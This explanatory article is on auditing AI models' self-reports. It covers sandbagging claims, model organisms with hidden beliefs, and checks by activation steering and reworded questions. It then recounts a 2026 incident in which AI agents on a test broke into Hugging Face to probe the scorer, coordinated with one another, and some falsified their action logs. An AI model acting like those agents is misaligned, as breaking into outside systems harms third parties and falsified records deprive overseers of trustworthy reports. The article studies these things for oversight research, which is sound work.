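If an auditor asks the same model repeatedly whether it sandbags, the answers are not independent even once we know whether it does, because they come from the same weights, including any quirk that makes the model confess falsely. It is therefore a mistake to multiply the odds by 2.1 for each new claim, which would take the probability of sandbagging from 10 per cent to about 50 after three claims and to over 99 after ten.

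In an extreme case, suppose that 20 per cent of honest models are "confessors", which claim to sandbag in 79 per cent of their responses, and that the other honest models never do. Honest models then make the claim in an average of 0.20 × 0.79, or 15.8 per cent, of responses. If 42 per cent of sandbaggers are also confessors, the average for sandbaggers is about 33 per cent. The first claim shows that the model is a confessor, so the ratio is 42/20, or 2.1. The next nine claims add no evidence, since honest confessors make them just as often as sandbagging ones. After ten claims, the probability that the model is sandbagging is still 19 per cent.

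Real models probably fall between this case and full independence. More answers from the model give a better estimate of how often it makes the claim, but the auditor also has to know how many honest models make it that often, which only tests on more models can show.

Two sandbaggers are too few to establish much about sandbaggers in general. If the adapter raised the rate of such claims in only half of all sandbagging models, there would still be a one in four chance that it did so in both of two models picked at random. Cedar and Oak were not a random pair, since the same team made both from the same base model and gave both a password. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may have reacted to something else that these models share with its training set, such as their style or the way they were made.

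The comparison group is also a problem, because it was a limited set of models with other hidden behaviours, and the researchers had no harmless Llama models of this size to use instead. A broader set might make false claims more or less often than 15.8 per cent of the time, so the ratio of 2.1 is an estimate that could easily change. Nobody knows what the ratio would be for an ordinary model straight from its developer.

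### Checking a report

Pieces of evidence that could be wrong for different reasons support a report more strongly than repeated answers from the same model do. Suppose a model recommends flats and reports that it favours the cheapest one, whatever the user asks for. An auditor can check this report in four ways.

To test a report, the auditor writes down what it implies for cases nobody has tried, choosing cases where other explanations imply something different. For instance, the cheapest flat could have a terrible commute for a user who has said they hate commuting. Someone who hasn't seen the report should make predictions too, because the report adds information only if it leads to better predictions.

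Cooney and colleagues tested their own model organisms in this way. They used questions that never asked about a hidden belief but to which it was relevant, such as the French translation or a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60 per cent of new cases for one base model and 78 per cent for the other. An older organism, supposed to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time. If it had reported "I believe the user is female", this test would have shown the report to be only partly right.

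**Matching internal evidence can support a report.** If price drives the recommendations, some activations should carry information about price before the model answers. A probe or a natural language autoencoder might find them. Finding them is only weak support on its own, since a model could represent price without using it to make recommendations.

The auditor then changes the activations so that an expensive flat registers as cheap, without changing the text. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should switch to that flat. To test the report, the auditor would have to weaken or reverse the effect of price on the choice and see whether the model stops reporting that it favours low prices. If the choices change but the report doesn't, as happened with Ferrara's "pain" pattern, the report isn't based on whatever produces the choices.

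**Rewording the question can help test a report.** A neutral version would be "What most affects which flat you recommend?", and a reversed one "Is it true that price makes no difference to you?" Putting each question to a fresh copy of the model prevents it from seeing its earlier answers and trying to match them. Matching answers are evidence that the model isn't just agreeing with the questioner, but a model that has memorised a description or is concealing something could also give them. Training may help. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about named behaviours, and it became more than 90 per cent accurate at judging whether a model had a given behaviour.

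The wording of a check can also change what it is meant to measure. Cooney and colleagues warn that supplying the first words of an answer may alter a model's belief if those words contain part of the answer. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across two conversations may have been honest in both.

### Why the agents joined the attack

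After a real incident, investigators may have only the records to work from. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers, among other things, why they did it. Two people from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

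METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks, which was the obvious explanation. The investigators based this on an analysis, done by AI agents, of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. About 60 per cent were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or records.

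Other evidence fits this conclusion. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have seemed of little use. They had also worked out how to produce the final answer the test required, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

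An observer who knew how the scoring worked but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain them. The same actions could come from an agent that wanted a passing score but was wrong about the scorer, or from one that wanted something else entirely. The written reasoning contained the mistaken belief, and given that belief, the actions look like a reasonable way to get a passing score.

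The reasoning could be misleading. Many agents tried to find ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although the ones METR found were small tests. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, however, and at least one doubted that anyone was logging it. This makes it less likely that they wrote it to deceive the scorer, though METR isn't sure why they left it alone. The reasons they wrote down may still be incomplete, or may not have caused what they did. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and seem to have joined in the hope of finding something useful.

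METR acknowledges that its counts are weak. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and it was often hard to tell whether agents wanted records of other attempts or wanted to understand the scorer. They delegated the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it found.

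The statements of the 97 agents that mentioned the scorer also count as far fewer than 97 independent reports, because nearly all of the agents were copies of one or two models and they had been reading one another's messages. Their agreement is good evidence that they often gave this reason, but much weaker evidence that the reason drove their behaviour.

An experiment could separate the two motives more cleanly by giving new copies of the main model a choice between information about the scorer and a set of solutions. Moving the coin separated the possible objectives of the CoinRun agent in much the same way. METR could not run such an experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and the investigators could not question it either.
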